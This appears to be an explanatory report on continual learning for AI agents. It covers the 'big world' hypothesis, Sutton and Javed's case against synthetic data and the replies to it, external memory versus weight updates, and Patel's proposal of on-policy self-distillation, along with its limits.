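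A small example shows why this calls for continual learning. Suppose an agent has to predict y = x² for values of x between 0 and 10, but can store only two numbers, the slope and height of a straight line. If it uses the best single line for the whole range, its error reaches 16.7 at the ends. If it refits the line as it moves, so that each line covers a stretch only one unit wide, its error never exceeds 0.17. The agent has to keep learning, even though the curve never changes, because it has too little memory to store the whole curve.

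*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarizes two reasons Javed and Sutton give for doubting that more powerful computers will eventually solve the problem. More computing power lets people measure the world in finer detail, so there is more to model. It also lets them deploy more complex agents, which become part of the world that everyone else has to predict. As a small example, Astra found two new flaws during OpenAI's security test, and repairing them will change the software that the next model works with.

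Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, formalized the hypothesis mathematically by treating the agent as part of its world. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its current color and those of its eight neighbors. Patterns in the grid can form a working computer. However large the computer is, it occupies a finite part of the infinite grid, so it is always smaller than its world.

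They then scored agents on what they call interactivity, which they measured in their experiments as how much continued learning reduced an agent's prediction errors, compared with a copy that had stopped learning. Agents that repeat one action forever score zero because they soon have nothing left to learn, as do agents that act at random, because no agent can learn to predict random behavior. To score well, an agent has to keep moving on to things that are new but learnable, so any agent that stops learning falls short of the best score.

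That conclusion depends heavily on the scoring. A payroll department doesn't care how much its software still has to learn, as long as everyone gets paid correctly. The experiments may matter more in practice. Ordinary deep networks had trouble continuing to learn in this setting, while simplified networks, which can compute only linear functions, did better as they got larger. Building a system that never stops learning may therefore require changing how networks learn, as well as continuing to train them.

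### Sutton and Javed's case, and the replies

Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed argued in an August 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast that agents should learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton said that "continual learning" would once have been a strange phrase, because all learning was continual. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. They aim to build a system with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

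Sutton's main target was synthetic data, which is training material that AI systems or simulators generate. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data* reports his objections that no one can generate realistic data about other people's minds and that any simulation of the physical world is "microscopic" compared with the real thing. He also complained that someone has to decide which data to generate, so the system is limited by what people think it should learn. Waymo had a version of this problem when its cars drove into floods, even though its simulator could generate floods.

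The Next Web replies that the objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released about 10 trillion. Models get worse when they train repeatedly on their own output, but later research found that this happens when synthetic data replaces human data, not when developers add it to human data.

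In a broader reply, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares language models to ghosts distilled from human writing, while Sutton wants something more like an animal that grows up through experience. Karpathy considers language models a legitimate route to useful AI. His view doesn't show that they can keep up with a changing world, but human writing records the experience of billions of people, and it keeps growing.

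A more theoretical reply starts from the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that as different models improve, they come to represent reality in the same way. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* suggests that, if this is true, training in a wide enough range of simulations might lead an agent to the rules that produce reality. The agent could then act in the real world without further training. However, even an agent that knew these rules would still have to look up the tax rate a legislature chose last week.

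The most relevant reply for office work is that a job involves only a small part of the world. A system that processes invoices doesn't need to model other people's minds in any detail. If it has enough capacity for everything the job requires, the hypothesis doesn't apply to it, and it needs to learn only when the job changes.

The hypothesis also leaves largely open where the learning has to happen. Lewandowski and colleagues require the agent's internal state, which they compare to a network's weights, to keep changing. But notes and stored documents can change too. A model with fixed weights and a growing memory arguably still learns, so the practical dispute is about which lessons can be kept in notes and which have to be trained into the weights.

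### Learning on the job in late 2026

Most products store new lessons outside the weights. When a long session filled Astra's input, OpenAI's programming tool Codex used to replace the older material with a summary, which could lose details such as why an earlier fix had failed. At Astra's launch, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes and search the earlier material. Dan Biderman of Engram, a start-up working on AI memory, says in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that current solutions are mostly externalized memory. People also use notes, he says, but they come back to work the next day with new intuitions about where to look.

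Some products do update the weights. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, learns from more than 400 million requests a day. It can do this because it learns the same thing from every request, namely which edits people accept. As of June 2026, Patel had not seen a system learn different things for different users this way, because one person's work produces too little data for the usual training methods.

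Patel's proposed solution is on-policy self-distillation, a technique that other researchers had already developed. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A model works with a user for a long session and keeps everything it has seen in its input.
2. The model with this record becomes the teacher. The same model without the record is the student.
3. The student attempts real tasks. For each token, the training program compares the student's probabilities with the ones the teacher would have given.
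4. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Suppose the teacher has found that a company's search tool shows only ten results at a time, the limitation that misled GPT-5.2 in the Corecraft test. The teacher assigns a 90% probability to fetching the next page, while the student assigns 10%. Training raises the student's probability, and afterward the student fetches the next page without a record of the session.

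This doesn't require a grader, so it suits work that nobody can score automatically. It also gives feedback on every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give one score for a whole attempt. The student learns what was useful about the session without having to memorize the transcript.

After the student makes a mistake, it continues along a path the teacher would never have taken, so the teacher's advice becomes less useful. Researchers have proposed having the teacher rewrite the attempt from the mistake onward. A more basic problem is that the student can only learn what the teacher learned. Claude Opus 4.7 finished an ARC-AGI-3 level while holding a false theory about teleporting. If it had then gone through self-distillation, the theory could have become permanent.

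Patel also suggests a more speculative method, which he calls dreaming. The model would build a simulation of a user's workplace and practice there, using a lot of computation to make up for having little real experience. EfficientZero did something similar with Atari games. But a workplace is much harder to simulate, and Sutton's objection to simulators applies here. If the simulation is inaccurate, the model will practice the wrong thing thousands of times.

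Any method that changes the weights also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases old skills. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable" with ideas from his own research. Patel expects self-distillation to cause less forgetting than ordinary training on transcripts, because it changes the model only as much as the task requires.

In the June essay, Patel predicted that by the end of 2027 a model might work alongside someone for a week, receive a thumbs up and absorb what it had learned. This had not happened by late November 2026. Patel still argued that missing learning abilities hold models back at work, and said of GPT-6, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor".

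Even with a working method, developers would also need permission to use the data. Patel wants each model to learn from all of its users, which conflicts with AI firms' promises to their business customers. A developer could give each customer a separate set of weights, but each copy would then have to learn from a single customer's experience, which is what current training methods do worst.
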